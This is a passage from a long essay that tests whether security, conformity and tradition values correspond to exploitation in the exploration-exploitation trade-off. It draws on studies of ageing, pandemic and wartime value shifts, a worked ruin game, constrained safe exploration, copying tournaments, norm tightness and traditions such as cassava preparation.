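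The evidence on random exploration favours declining abilities as the explanation. Phelps and colleagues fitted a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it crosses a threshold and triggers a choice. Older players processed the rewards less clearly in the one-choice games, and they required more evidence before choosing in both the one-choice and the longer games. Giving them the younger players' threshold in the model raised decision noise by 18.5% in the one-choice games and 29.4% in the longer ones. Older people may therefore be cautious partly because caution prevents mistakes they would otherwise make, which is close to Schwartz's account of physical ageing. Politically conservative people showed the same caution in the fast decisions described earlier.

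Mata, Wilke and Czienskowski (2013), in *Foraging across the life span*, also found a trend towards less exploration with age in two foraging tasks, including a search through memory. The decline may start well before old age. In *Less spatial exploration is associated with poorer spatial memory in midlife adults*, middle-aged people covered less ground in a maze than young adults, paused for longer, and were later worse at finding their way.

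### Childhood

Gopnik argues that childhood evolved as a time for exploration. Human children depend on others for food until at least 15, whereas chimpanzees produce as much as they eat by about seven. Children's brains also need a lot of energy, using more than 60% of a resting four-year-old's calories, compared with about 20% of an adult's. In return, she thinks, children get a protected period in which to try things out, and as adults they use what they learned.

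This arrangement meets the fourth test unusually well because the child who explores and the adult who exploits are the same person, so both serve the same interests. Gopnik compares the arrangement to simulated annealing, a search method that begins with large random jumps and gradually makes smaller ones. The early jumps make it less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution than a search that makes only small improvements.

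Her argument also suggests a third reason to explore early, which is that parents bear the consequences of a child's mistakes. *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans* reports that young orangutans' exploration of objects peaked at about age two and was close to zero by weaning, at 7 to 8.5 years. An eight-year-old orangutan may have decades to live, so a short horizon can't be why it stops exploring. It may have learned enough, or it may stop because it now bears the consequences of its own mistakes. If the second explanation also holds for people, becoming a parent could reduce exploration without shortening the parent's horizon, because a new parent bears the consequences of two people's mistakes.

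The evidence on children is less consistent. According to *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play*, Meder and colleagues found that random exploration decreased between the ages of four and nine, while Pelz and Kidd found that older children explored more broadly and younger ones tended to repeat themselves. The difference may depend on whether researchers count inconsistent choices as exploration. The trade-off may not apply in the first months of life. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* proposes that infants spend these months learning without set goals, and a baby who can hardly move has few options to choose between.

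### Do values and exploration change together?

The ages at which exploration and values change don't match well. Random exploration seems to fall during primary school, mostly before children are old enough for Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Values in the German population changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, an age range that Phelps and colleagues' two groups barely cover. Stimulation and exploration are both lower in old age, but older players still adjusted their search for information to the horizon, which is the part of their behaviour that most clearly involves the trade-off.

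The missing study of values and exploration in the same adults would help here, but it could mislead if it measured them only once in a sample of mixed ages. If stimulation correlated with age at −0.37 and exploration at −0.30, the two would correlate with each other at about 0.11 just because both fall with age.

Following people through the birth of a first child would be more informative. If new parents' values shift towards conservation while their information bonus in the horizon task stays the same, the shift probably isn't a change in how they explore. If both change, researchers would still need to find out whether the parents value information less or have just become less willing to risk a bad result.

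## Security values under threat: pandemic, crisis and the risk of ruin

While age shortens the time a person has left to use what she learns, a crisis can make what she already knows out of date. Bandit theory has no general answer for a world that keeps changing, because new knowledge goes out of date as well as old (the restless bandits described earlier). A single upheaval followed by stability is simpler. Suppose every café near the newcomer's office changes hands on the same day. Her favourite was a 7 yesterday, but now she knows no more about it than about the others, and whatever she learns will stay true for years. She should try several cafés, mostly in the first weeks.

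If people's values follow this logic, openness to change should rise when a crisis begins and fall back as people get to know their new circumstances. Schwartz's account predicts the opposite, because a crisis makes people more anxious about uncertainty and should push them towards conservation.

### The pandemic

In *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2022) compared Australians' values before and after the outbreak of COVID-19, using surveys they had begun three years earlier. They surveyed 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 in November and December. The four broad groups of values had been stable before the pandemic. By April, conservation values had become more important and openness values less important, and both changes were larger among people who worried more about the pandemic. Schwartz's account predicts these changes, which are the opposite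 of those the newcomer should make.

In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers report that conservation stayed high through the end of 2020, even though few Australians had caught the virus. Openness recovered only partly. People came to care more about independence and intellectual pursuits, but still placed less importance on pleasure and enjoyment than before the pandemic. The University of Western Australia's *Personal values found to backflip during COVID-19* (2021) adds that stimulation had been losing importance before the pandemic and then fell faster, so the virus can't account for the whole decline.

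Bojanowska and colleagues' *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* found the same split within openness, but earlier in the pandemic. It compared answers from nine months before the first lockdown with answers from two and four weeks into it. Average ratings of self-direction in thought rose from 4.84 to 5.02 and then 5.05, or about 0.3 standard deviations in total. Self-direction in action and stimulation hardly changed, and hedonism fell. Personal and societal security both rose in the first two weeks, but after four weeks the increase was no longer statistically significant.

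In Italy, Vecchione found no average change in any of the four groups of values over 100 days of the pandemic, although people whose income had fallen were more likely to move towards conservation. But the study, *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, has no measurements from before the outbreak, so it would have missed an early jump like the one in Poland. The University of Salzburg's *Changing Values. The Rise in Conservatism in the Corona Crisis* (2021) surveyed the same Austrians again after a year and reports growing conservatism. The survey also asked some 300 questions about political and social attitudes, so "conservatism" may cover more than conservation values.

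The clearest contrary result comes from Germany. In *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch (2024) surveyed 1,328 students at a university in Aachen, a different group each January from 2019 to 2022. The students rated 12 values from 0 to 80 while working through a career decision of their own, and the researchers subtracted each student's average rating from that student's ratings.

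| Value | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial security | 9.95 | 10.20 | 9.06 | 10.45 |
| Freedom and independence | 4.77 | 4.33 | 6.39 | 7.04 |
| Intellectual fulfilment | 4.26 | 2.42 | 5.30 | 3.84 |
| Excitement and new experiences | −1.42 | −1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Freedom and independence rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation between 2020 and 2022. The differences in financial security and excitement were small enough to be due to chance. Intellectual fulfilment rose during the second lockdown and then fell back, roughly as the newcomer's exploration would. But it had also dropped between 2019 and 2020, before the pandemic reached Germany.

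These students weren't in much financial danger. On a scale where 3 meant no change, they rated the pandemic's effect on their own finances at 3.02 in 2021 and its effect on their social life at 0.83. A question about financial security also doesn't measure fear of infection. The German result therefore shows that a severe disruption of daily life needn't make people more conservative when they don't feel their livelihood is at stake, but it doesn't show that security values stay flat under threat.

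### Hardship and war

The 2008 financial crisis threatened livelihoods. *Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) uses seven rounds of the European Social Survey to compare values in 2002–2008 with those in 2010–2014. The sample was 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries. Security, tradition and benevolence became more important after the crisis, and conformity somewhat more so, while self-direction, stimulation and hedonism became less important.

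Sortheix and colleagues expected these shifts to be larger in countries that spent little on welfare, where losing a job causes more hardship. Power roughly fit this expectation, rising in low-spending countries and falling in high-spending ones. But tradition and benevolence increased more where the state gave more protection, which fear of hardship can't easily explain.

Reeskens and Vandecasteele (2017), in *Hard times and European youth*, used the same survey and came to a different conclusion. They examined whether young people's values varied with unemployment, over time within countries and across countries in 2010. Trust in politics and satisfaction with life worsened with economic risk, but values were "immune to economic risk". Both results can be right, because values could have shifted across Europe after 2008 without shifting more where more young people were out of work. But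 if values were a response to danger, they should have shifted most where the danger was greatest, so the second result makes the first harder to attribute to the crisis.

In Senegal, hardship raised the importance of power rather than security. Tobita, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, surveyed 60 households in the city of Saint-Louis in 2018 and another 200 in 2022, after the pandemic and a sharp rise in food prices. Daily spending per person had fallen by a fifth. Respondents repeatedly picked the descriptions most and least like them from sets of six, which gave each value a score between −1 and 1. Security, conformity and tradition all changed by less than 0.04. Self-direction fell by 0.28, achievement rose by 0.23 and power rose by 0.43. The power item describes someone who wants to be rich, so people who had become poorer seem to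 have cared more about money but no more about safety or custom.

Two features of the study make the fall in self-direction less convincing. The 2022 survey covered a wider range of neighbourhoods, and 29% of its respondents had never been to school, compared with 18% in the earlier survey. The scoring also means that a rise in some values must be offset by a fall in others. Power and achievement rose by a combined 0.66, so the other nine values had to fall by the same amount, even if nobody cared less about them. Daniel and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaire, so in Australia, too, conservation could rise only if other values fell.

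War is the most severe threat in this literature. *Value changes during war* (2025) followed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 from a few weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023 to eight months later. Societal security and power over others became more important to them, and achievement and freedom of action less important. But among those who saw more danger to people close to them, concern for personal security fell more than among others, and concern for freedom of action fell less. Someone whose brother is at the front may think less about her own safety. A single setting that moves everyone from openness towards conservation under threat would not produce this pattern.

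Some of these changes also pass quickly. Tobita and colleagues cite research on young Finns that found a sharp but brief rise in security values after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hannes and colleagues, citing the same research, report that values returned to their earlier levels within eleven days to five months.

Together, the studies support a modest but unreliable rise in security values under threat. They give little support to a general rise in openness when old knowledge becomes outdated. Stimulation, the value most obviously linked to trying new things, did not rise significantly in any of them.

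### Wanting what is missing

Values usually lose importance when circumstances block them, which spares people frustration. Schwartz makes an exception for security and power, which people value more when they lack them. This would explain why security in particular should gain importance. Schwartz suggests that Abraham Maslow's distinction between growth needs and deficit needs may account for the exception. A deficit need, like hunger, gets stronger the longer it goes unmet.

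This explains the lockdown results fairly well. Lockdowns closed bars and cancelled holidays but left people free to read and think at home, so stimulation and pleasure should lose importance but self-direction in thought should not. It also fits the rise in power values in Senegal. The German students are an exception, because they came to value freedom more when lockdowns restricted it. Hannes and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people notice what they are missing. That reasoning is sensible, but it would apply to nearly any value.

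Schwartz's observation is awkward for the view that security is a form of exploitation. Exploitation becomes less attractive when the familiar option gets worse. If the newcomer's café starts serving bad food, she has more reason to look elsewhere. But a man whose bank has just failed wants safety more, and he may have to try something unfamiliar to get it. Wanting security and preferring the familiar option often lead to the same choice in quiet times, but they can lead to different choices in a crisis.

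### A game with nothing to learn

Caution can be right even for someone who isn't risk-averse, as a game of 100 rounds shows. One option pays 0.5 a round. The other pays 0.6, but each use carries a 2% chance that the game ends after that round's payment. The player knows the payoffs and the risk from the start.

Taking the safe option throughout yields 50. Taking the other throughout yields

0.6 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁹⁹) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/0.02 ≈ 26.

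The second option pays a fifth more per round but earns about half as much overall, because the player has only a 13% chance of getting through all 100 rounds. Even a 0.4% danger per round is enough to make the safe option better. The cautious player is earning as much as she can and has nothing to learn from either option, though someone who watched a single round might think she was passing up reward out of timidity.

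She can do slightly better by switching to the riskier option near the end. A 2% chance of ruin reduces her expected earnings by 2% of whatever she could still earn, and the riskier option yields 0.1 more, so the risk is worth taking once her remaining earnings are below 5, which happens with ten rounds to go. The best plan is to play safe for 90 rounds and then switch, which yields about 50.5.

A longer horizon favours exploration, but in the ruin game it favours caution, and a player near the end can afford to gamble. This gives a way to tell the two motives apart. It also means that neither motive explains all the differences between age groups. If people valued security only because they had a future to protect, young adults should value it most, whereas it becomes more important with age. (Older people may face a higher chance of ruin from the same risk, as they did from the virus, and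 that would push the other way.)

The ruin game fails the first two of the four tests because the player knows both options equally well and learns nothing from either. It partly meets the third because the right choice depends on the horizon, but in the opposite direction from the one the test requires. It fully passes only the fourth, because the player has a single objective. This conflict between safety and reward is therefore not an exploration–exploitation trade-off.

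### Learning under a limit on harm

Most dangerous situations also contain something to learn. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, researchers study this combination as safe exploration. A common way to write the problem is to give the learner two running totals, one for reward and one for harm, and a limit *L*:

choose the policy with the highest expected total reward, among those whose expected total harm is at most *L*.

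If ruin counts as one unit of harm in the ruin game and *L* is 0.05, the player may accept at most a 5% chance of ruin. Taking the riskier option twice carries a chance of just under 4%, and taking it three times just under 6%. She may therefore take it only twice, and should do so in the last two rounds, for an expected total of about 50.2. Without the limit, the best plan takes the risk ten times, which raises the expected total by 0.3 but carries an 18% chance of ruin. The limit therefore rules out risks that would be worth taking for the reward alone.

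The same limit would apply if she didn't know what the riskier option paid. She would have two tries to find out, however much a third might teach her. The limit caps how much she explores, but it isn't used to calculate what exploring is worth. Schwartz treats safety as a goal in its own right, so security as he describes it is more like the limit than the calculation. On this reading, security also fails the fourth test, because reward and harm are separate objectives.

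Keeping to a limit on harm can itself require exploration, though. A learner who doesn't know which actions are dangerous has to find out, and do so safely. She can study records of what happened to others, practise in a simulation, or start from actions known to be safe and move outwards in small steps. A reckless learner needs none of this. Similarly, someone frightened of a virus may read far more about how it spreads than someone who doesn't care whether she catches it.

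### Preventing losses and pursuing gains

Security is closer to prevention focus, a concept in the theory of regulatory focus that E. Tory Higgins set out in 1997, than it is to exploitation. People with a prevention focus think in terms of duties and losses and most fear doing something wrong, while people with a promotion focus think in terms of hopes and gains and most fear missing a chance. Higgins treats the two as independent, so a person can be high or low on both.

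In *Associations Between Personal Values and Regulatory Focus*, Woltin and Sneddon compared both with Schwartz's values in four samples totalling 3,814 Australian adults. The table gives the range of correlations across the samples.

| Value | Prevention focus | Promotion focus |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.21 to 0.32 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| Tradition | 0.11 to 0.24 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| Security | 0.02 to 0.18 | −0.12 to −0.07 |
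| Self-direction | −0.13 to −0.05 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Stimulation | −0.27 to −0.05 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

Conservation is weakly associated with a focus on preventing losses. Oddly, security, the value closest to avoiding harm, has the weakest link of the three conservation values. This may be because one of the questionnaire's five prevention items measures how often respondents obeyed their parents' rules, which is closer to conformity than to a fear of loss. Two smaller studies that Woltin and Sneddon review, by Leikas and colleagues and by Keller and Kesberg, also linked prevention to conservation, but found hardly any link between promotion and openness.

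A prevention focus can make people appear to favor exploitation over exploration even when exploring would teach them nothing. Woltin and Sneddon cite experiments by Liberman and colleagues in which prevention-focused people were more reluctant than promotion-focused people to exchange objects they owned. Someone who refuses to swap one familiar object for another keeps what she has without passing up any new information.

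### Does danger only raise the price of exploring?

A defender of the claim can accept all of this and reply that danger is part of the exploration problem, as one of the downsides of trying something. On this view, people become less open in a crisis because exploring has become more dangerous, just as the newcomer would eat out less adventurously during an outbreak of food poisoning.

The arithmetic supports the reply. In the original example, the café was a 7, and the untried place had a 25% chance of being a 9 and was otherwise a 5. Now add a probability *h* that the first visit makes the newcomer so ill that she never buys lunch again, and suppose that if she stays well, she knows the kitchen is safe. With *n* lunches ahead of her, the visit changes her expected total by

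(0.5 − 7.5*h*) × (*n* − 1) − 1.

When *h* is 5%, the visit is worthwhile only if she has at least ten lunches left, instead of four. Once *h* reaches one in fifteen, it is never worthwhile, however many lunches she has left, because a longer future also means more to lose. A sensible explorer can become very conservative in a dangerous world, so a fall in stimulation during a pandemic doesn't refute the claim.

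But the reply makes the claim harder to test. If outdated knowledge calls for more exploration and danger calls for less, a defender can explain either result afterwards. The defender needs a prediction that separates the two effects, and the best candidate is that people should look for ways to learn without going out when their knowledge is outdated and going out is risky. The rise of self-direction in thought in Poland, and of independence and intellectual pursuits in Australia, fits this prediction. It fits Schwartz's explanation just as well, since thinking was one of the few pleasures that lockdowns did not restrict, and people can value their own ideas without seeking new information.

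The results on welfare spending fit the exploration–exploitation account less well. Unemployment benefits reduce what people lose when they try something new and fail. If people turned to tradition because they had more to lose by exploring, the shift should have been smaller in countries with generous welfare, but Sortheix and colleagues found that it was larger.

Even if the reply is right about stimulation, it explains only why people explore less, not why they would want safety in the ruin game, where there is nothing to explore. An experiment could test whether security is a form of exploitation or a limit on harm by having people answer Schwartz's questionnaire and then play both the ruin game and the horizon task. If security is a form of exploitation, people who value it highly should choose the less-tested machine less often than others do, and the difference should be greatest when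 they have six choices left. If it is a limit on harm, they should avoid the option that can end the game but seek information as readily as anyone else in the horizon task, where no choice can ruin them.

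## Conformity: copying others and following norms

Conformity and tradition both mean submitting to other people's expectations, but Schwartz distinguishes them by the source of those expectations. Someone who values conformity defers to people she deals with often, such as parents, teachers and bosses, whose expectations may change. Someone who values tradition defers to religious and cultural customs, which she takes as fixed.

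A conformist need not prefer the familiar. If a new manager replaces a filing system that has worked for twenty years with an untried one, an employee who values conformity will adopt it without complaint. Whether her conformity has anything to do with exploitation depends on why she conforms. She may think other people know better than she does, or she may expect to be worse off if she acts differently from them, even when they are wrong.

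### Copying as a way to learn

In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell and colleagues (2010) ran a computer tournament to find out when learners should copy. Each entry was a rule for how simulated agents should act in a bandit problem with 100 options. A few options had much higher payoffs than the rest, and any payoff could change between rounds. In each round, an agent made one of three moves.

- Innovate: learn exactly what one unknown option pays.
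- Observe: see an option that another agent is using and roughly what it pays, with some chance of error.
- Exploit: use a known option and collect its payoff.

Only Exploit earned anything, so an agent gave up a round's earnings whenever it learned. Agents died at random, after 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring that used the same rule. A rule's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of each simulation.

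The 104 entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together. Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's discountmachine won both stages. It learned almost entirely by observing, as did the runner-up. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote discountmachine so it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

The organisers hadn't expected this. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent no new option, mostly because it already knew the one it saw. Copying still won because agents usually exploit the best option they know, so a copier learns options that others have already selected. The tournament drew payoffs from an exponential distribution. If the mean payoff is 1, an agent that innovates can expect a payoff of 1, while the better of two options has a payoff of 1.5 on average and the best of five about 2.3. When Rendell and colleagues removed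 this advantage from the simulation, copying did poorly.

The winning rule also trusted old information less. It estimated an option's payoff as

*w*(1 − *p*)ⁱ + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ),

where *w* is the payoff it recorded *i* rounds ago, *m* is the average payoff of all options, and *p* is its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any one round. Suppose an option paid 10 ten rounds ago and the average is 2. The estimate is 6.8 if *p* is 5%, but only 2.9 if *p* is 20%. A copier who discounts old information like this is closer to Schwartz's conformity, which follows current expectations, than to his tradition.

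### A third move

Copying has no obvious place in a two-way trade-off between the unknown and the known. By the four tests, observing counts as exploration, because the agent gives up earnings now to learn about an option it doesn't know and can use later. But somebody else already knows the option, and a population of perfect copiers would soon have nothing new to copy. If people conform to learn, conformity is an easy way of exploring, which fits poorly with the claim that it belongs at the exploitation end. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, in which openness and conservation differ partly in how people learn (by themselves or from others) and not only in how much.

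Copying may not need a mechanism of its own. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that ordinary learning from rewards can explain important parts of how people copy, including strategies such as following the majority. Even so, a learner could still use what she already knows, look for something new herself, or copy someone else, and we couldn't tell from how often she tries something new whether she found it herself.

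Real people copy less than the tournament's winners did. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* mentions several laboratory experiments in which people copied too little to maximise their earnings. It also found more copying in China than in the West, so how much people copy probably depends partly on where they grew up.

How conformity affects exploration also depends on whom people copy. Morishita and Suzuki's review, *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026), describes their own experiment, in which people could choose a partner to learn from. Most preferred partners who explored less, and these people mainly copied their partner's choices. Those who preferred more exploratory partners mainly learned from the rewards their partner received. The first group's behaviour looks like conservation, since it combines copying with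 a preference for less exploratory people. But the review also describes an experiment in which watching highly exploratory agents led people to explore more, so conformity can increase exploration when the people being copied are explorers.

### Keeping to a convention one knows is worse

A town's traders hold their market on Tuesdays, and each earns 1. If they all moved to Saturday, each would earn 2, because more customers are free that day. But customers come only when there are plenty of stalls, so a trader who sets up alone on Saturday earns 0. Every trader knows all of this.

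Each of them should still come on Tuesday, because she would lose the 1 she now earns if she switched alone. She already knows about the better convention, isn't afraid of the unknown, and would learn nothing from looking at the figures again. The first two of the four tests therefore fail, even though everyone's only goal is to earn money.

A trader may still have something to learn about the other traders, such as how many would follow if someone moved first. If she has years of trading ahead of her, she might put up with a few empty Saturdays to find out. That would be exploration of other people's intentions rather than the conventions themselves, and she could probably learn as much by asking around.

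If earnings rise in proportion to the share of traders who turn up, and a share *x* has moved to Saturday, a Saturday trader earns 2*x* and a Tuesday trader earns 1 − *x*. Both earn the same when *x* is one third. Below that share, traders who have moved do better to go back, and above it the rest do better to follow. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* adds that people differ in how many others must move before they will, partly because some are more sensitive to norms or to risk. A trader who values conformity may just need to see more stalls on Saturday before she moves hers.

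Punishment can have the same effect when a lone switcher would otherwise gain. Suppose a trader could earn 1.2 by herself on Saturday, but the others would shun her, which would cost her 0.5. She should stay with Tuesday. This fits Schwartz's account of conformity. He says that both benevolence and conformity lead people to cooperate, but people who cooperate out of conformity do so to avoid bad outcomes for themselves.

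An experimenter could separate these motives by telling people which option is better and letting some of them choose in secret. People who had been copying for information should switch to the better option. Those who fear punishment should switch only if they can choose in secret, and those who need to match others should switch only if they expect enough others to switch too. Only the people copying for information faced an exploration problem.

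Pressure to match others can still affect how much people explore. In *Understanding Norm Change*, De, Nau and Gelfand (2017) modelled agents that choose between two conventions. An agent that doesn't match its partner loses a fraction of its payoff, called the "need for coordination". When this fraction is 1, the model is the same as the market example. If the two conventions have payoffs of 1 and 2, the worse one can survive when the need for coordination is at least 1/2, because an agent that switches alone then earns no more than before.

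In simulations with 2,500 agents, De and colleagues made the two conventions swap payoffs every 75 rounds. Each agent had its own exploration rate, the probability of trying a convention at random, and tended to copy both the conventions and the exploration rates of neighbours who earned more. Most agents ended up exploring very little when the need for coordination was high, but there was more exploration when it was lower.

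There is good reason to expect conformity and low exploration to occur together, because exploring has greater downsides when people have to match others, just as it does in a dangerous world. An agent that stays with its neighbours' convention need not know that convention any better than the alternative.

### Tight and loose cultures

Michele Gelfand, one of the three, is best known for comparing the strength of norms across countries. In her terms, tight cultures have strong norms and tolerate little deviance, while loose cultures have weaker norms and tolerate more. For *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), she and her colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, about half of them students. Respondents rated six statements about their country, for example that people there almost always comply with social norms. Ukraine (1.6) and Estonia (2.6) were the loosest, and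 Malaysia (11.8) and Pakistan (12.3) were the tightest. The United States scored 5.1.

Gelfand and colleagues argue that threats make norms tighter, because people who face war, hunger or disease need to coordinate to survive. The table gives some of the correlations with tightness, adjusted for national wealth.

| Threat | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
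| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Floods, cyclones and droughts | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Historical prevalence of disease | 0.36 |

The largest correlation is the least secure because, judging by its significance level, it is based on only about a dozen countries. All the correlations could also have other explanations, such as features that neighbouring countries share.

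The study also provides a rough check on whether tightness has to do with the unknown. Tightness correlated at 0.43 with Schwartz's country-level measure of conservatism, which covers keeping things as they are, group solidarity and tradition. It did not correlate significantly with his measures of autonomy, the closest country-level counterpart to openness to change, or with uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how much stress an unknown future causes in a society. Singapore is one of the tightest countries in the study but ranked lowest on uncertainty avoidance. Gelfand and colleagues suggest that clear norms may relieve people of uncertainty, in which case people in tight cultures would be less anxious about it.

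I would expect a stronger link between tightness and uncertainty avoidance if tight norms were mainly a way of keeping to known options. But only a little over twenty countries seem to have had scores on Schwartz's measures, so modest links could have gone unnoticed. *Ecological and cultural factors underlying the global distribution of prejudice* also cites research finding that tighter nations and American states were less open to new ideas, as the claim predicts.

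Later research has mostly supported the link with threat. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* lists studies that found it among American states, Chinese provinces and non-industrial societies. It also cites evidence that societies with a history of rice farming have tighter norms, because growing rice took a lot of labour that farmers had to coordinate. This fits the coordination explanation especially well, since rice farmers can need one another's help without facing any particular threat.

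In *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024) compared surveys from 2019 with surveys from March to July 2020, covering 30,431 respondents in 43 countries. The average tightness of norms fell slightly, from 1.90 to 1.81, although they had predicted that it would rise. In 35 of the countries, it didn't change significantly. Norms about hand washing became stronger in nearly every country.

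Andrighetto and colleagues think that culture may change too slowly for a few months of threat to matter, or that each threat may strengthen only the norms that help against it. The first explanation is plausible, because countries' scores in 2019 correlated at 0.89 with those from the original study, nearly two decades earlier. It also makes the theory hard to test, because a test could take generations. Australians had come to value conservation more by April 2020, so people's values can apparently shift while the norms around them stay much the same.

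### Dissenters as explorers for the group

The claim might be more plausible if it is about groups. A group also has to choose between using what it knows and exploring what it doesn't, and its dissenters could explore while everyone else exploits. The members who were slow to adopt the shared code in March's simulated organisation played a similar role.

The lunch example shows why a group might need such people. On average, going next door makes the newcomer's lunch that day one point worse and every later lunch half a point better, so with only two lunches left she loses half a point overall by going. Suppose four colleagues share her tastes, eat at the same café, and will hear about the visit before their own last lunch. The visit then improves five later lunches instead of one, and the group gains 1.5 points on average. The group is better off if someone goes, but each member would prefer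 that a colleague do it.

Economists call this free-riding, and Morishita and Suzuki cite theoretical work in which it makes groups explore less than would be best for them. They report mixed evidence from experiments. In some, people explored less in groups than alone, although the groups did better overall. People who like novelty for its own sake would help solve the problem, because they would explore anyway. This is an attractive explanation of why both openness and conservation persist. If it is right, the trade-off is a property of the group, with some people exploring and others exploiting.

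It also requires the group to have something like a single objective, and the tournament gives reason not to assume one. Rules that did well in competition tended to produce low earnings when a whole population used them, so selection among individuals rewarded copying beyond the point where it served the population. Kevin Laland, one of the organisers, described copiers to Science News as "information scroungers". If dissenters lose out by exploring while everyone shares the benefit, something else has to keep them from dying out or giving up, such as admiration for people whose experiments succeed.

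Many dissenters aren't exploring. A man who refuses to join a custom because he thinks it cruel may have no interest in what happens when he stays away. Lone dissenters also can't test conventions such as which day to hold the market. A trader who sets up alone on Saturday sells nothing, whether a full Saturday market would pay everyone 2 or only 0.5. To find out, the traders would have to move together for a while, or watch another town that already trades on Saturdays.

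*Across-Time Change and Variation in Cultural Tightness-Looseness* mentions research in which very tight and very loose nations both had lower happiness, worse health and lower income per person than moderate ones. We would expect this pattern if groups needed to balance exploring and exploiting. A need to balance order and freedom would also produce it, even if groups had nothing new to learn by exploring.

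Better evidence for the group-level account would show that groups learn from their dissenters. Other members would adopt the dissenters' innovations when these work and drop them when they don't, and groups would tolerate more dissent when they have longer to use what they learn. Researchers could test this by measuring people's values and then giving small groups a bandit problem to play. If the account is right, groups that mix people high in openness with people high in conservation should earn more than groups of either kind alone, and their advantage should grow with the number of rounds left. The advantage should disappear when players can't see one another's results, because no one else can then use a dissenter's discoveries.

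## Tradition: stored knowledge or attachment to what exists

A group can keep what its explorers discovered by turning it into a custom, which later members follow without exploring for themselves. The political writer Edmund Burke defended tradition in this way in 1790, against the French revolutionaries. He thought that one person's stock of reason is small, and compared inherited custom to a bank to which many generations had contributed. In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek added that groups follow different rules, often unplanned, and that the rules of groups that prosper tend to spread. A rule can therefore carry knowledge that none of its followers could put into words.

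On this reading, keeping a tradition means exploiting what other people learned by exploring. Tradition would then fit the claim better than security, which looked more like limiting harm, or conformity, which is often about coordination.

### A recipe nobody can explain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example is cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces his account of how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, then leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

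Boiling alone removes cassava's bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but people who eat cassava prepared this way for years can still develop goitre or lose the use of their legs. Henrich imagines a mother who tests which preparation steps she can skip. She drops the tedious ones, the food isn't bitter and nobody falls ill. Years or decades later her family develops chronic poisoning, but she would struggle to connect it with a food they had always eaten.

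Her experiment fails the second of the four tests because it gives her no information she can use. If the harm takes ten years to appear, five years of healthy meals are equally likely whether the skipped steps matter or not, so they shouldn't change her estimate. Only someone who compared many families over decades could learn whether the steps matter. If there is an exploration–exploitation trade-off here, it is a trade-off for the group over generations, not for the mother.

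It's also unclear whether anyone ever explored deliberately. Families may have varied the recipe by accident while their neighbours copied whoever seemed healthiest. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex blog post about Henrich's work, criticises him for doing little to demystify the phrase "cultural evolution".

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the cooks need much faith in tradition. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent acute sickness. The last step is only waiting, and Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on Tukanoan cassava, told them that it gives the bread a better texture and a taste like sourdough. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have learned to like this taste because their bread has always had it, and suggest giving people from other cultures bread made with and without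 the wait. If outsiders also preferred the bread made with it, taste alone could keep the practice going, even though the recipe would also protect people from a danger they didn't know about.

Stored knowledge may also benefit someone other than the person who uses it. According to the University of Notre Dame's essay, cultural evolution favours practices that help a community survive and reproduce, which aren't always moral, pleasant or efficient. A custom of having many children could spread because its followers have more children to pass it on to, whatever its effect on the mothers. A mother who follows it isn't exploiting the option that is best by her own standards.

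### When the knowledge goes stale

A custom can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of a change that makes a practice pointless. After 20 generations, or roughly 500 years, the chance that the practice is still useful is 36%. That chance is 82% if the risk per generation is 1%, and about 1% if the risk is 20%.

Suppose that a practice that fits is worth 7, one that no longer fits is worth 3, and an untested alternative is worth 5 on average. Someone who can't see the results for herself should abandon the practice once the chance that it fits falls below a half. This happens after 14 generations if the chance of change is 5% per generation, and after 69 if it is 1%.

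This calculation assumes that nobody has tested the practice since it began. But if families who skip a step in a thousand-year-old recipe still fall ill because of it, and others stop copying them, the recipe can be up to date. Age is therefore a poor guide to whether a practice still works. A better guide is how recently people who dropped it did worse than people who kept it.

Spices show how a practice might survive the loss of its purpose. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world. Cooks in hot countries used more spices, and more of the ones that best kill bacteria, which suggests that spicing spread because it protected people from spoiled food. But people who grow up with chillies also come to love them. In highland Mexico, children acquire the taste gradually and without pressure, because they want to be like the people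 they admire. Refrigeration makes the protection less important, but people who love chillies would have no reason to stop eating them on learning that their meat was safe without them.

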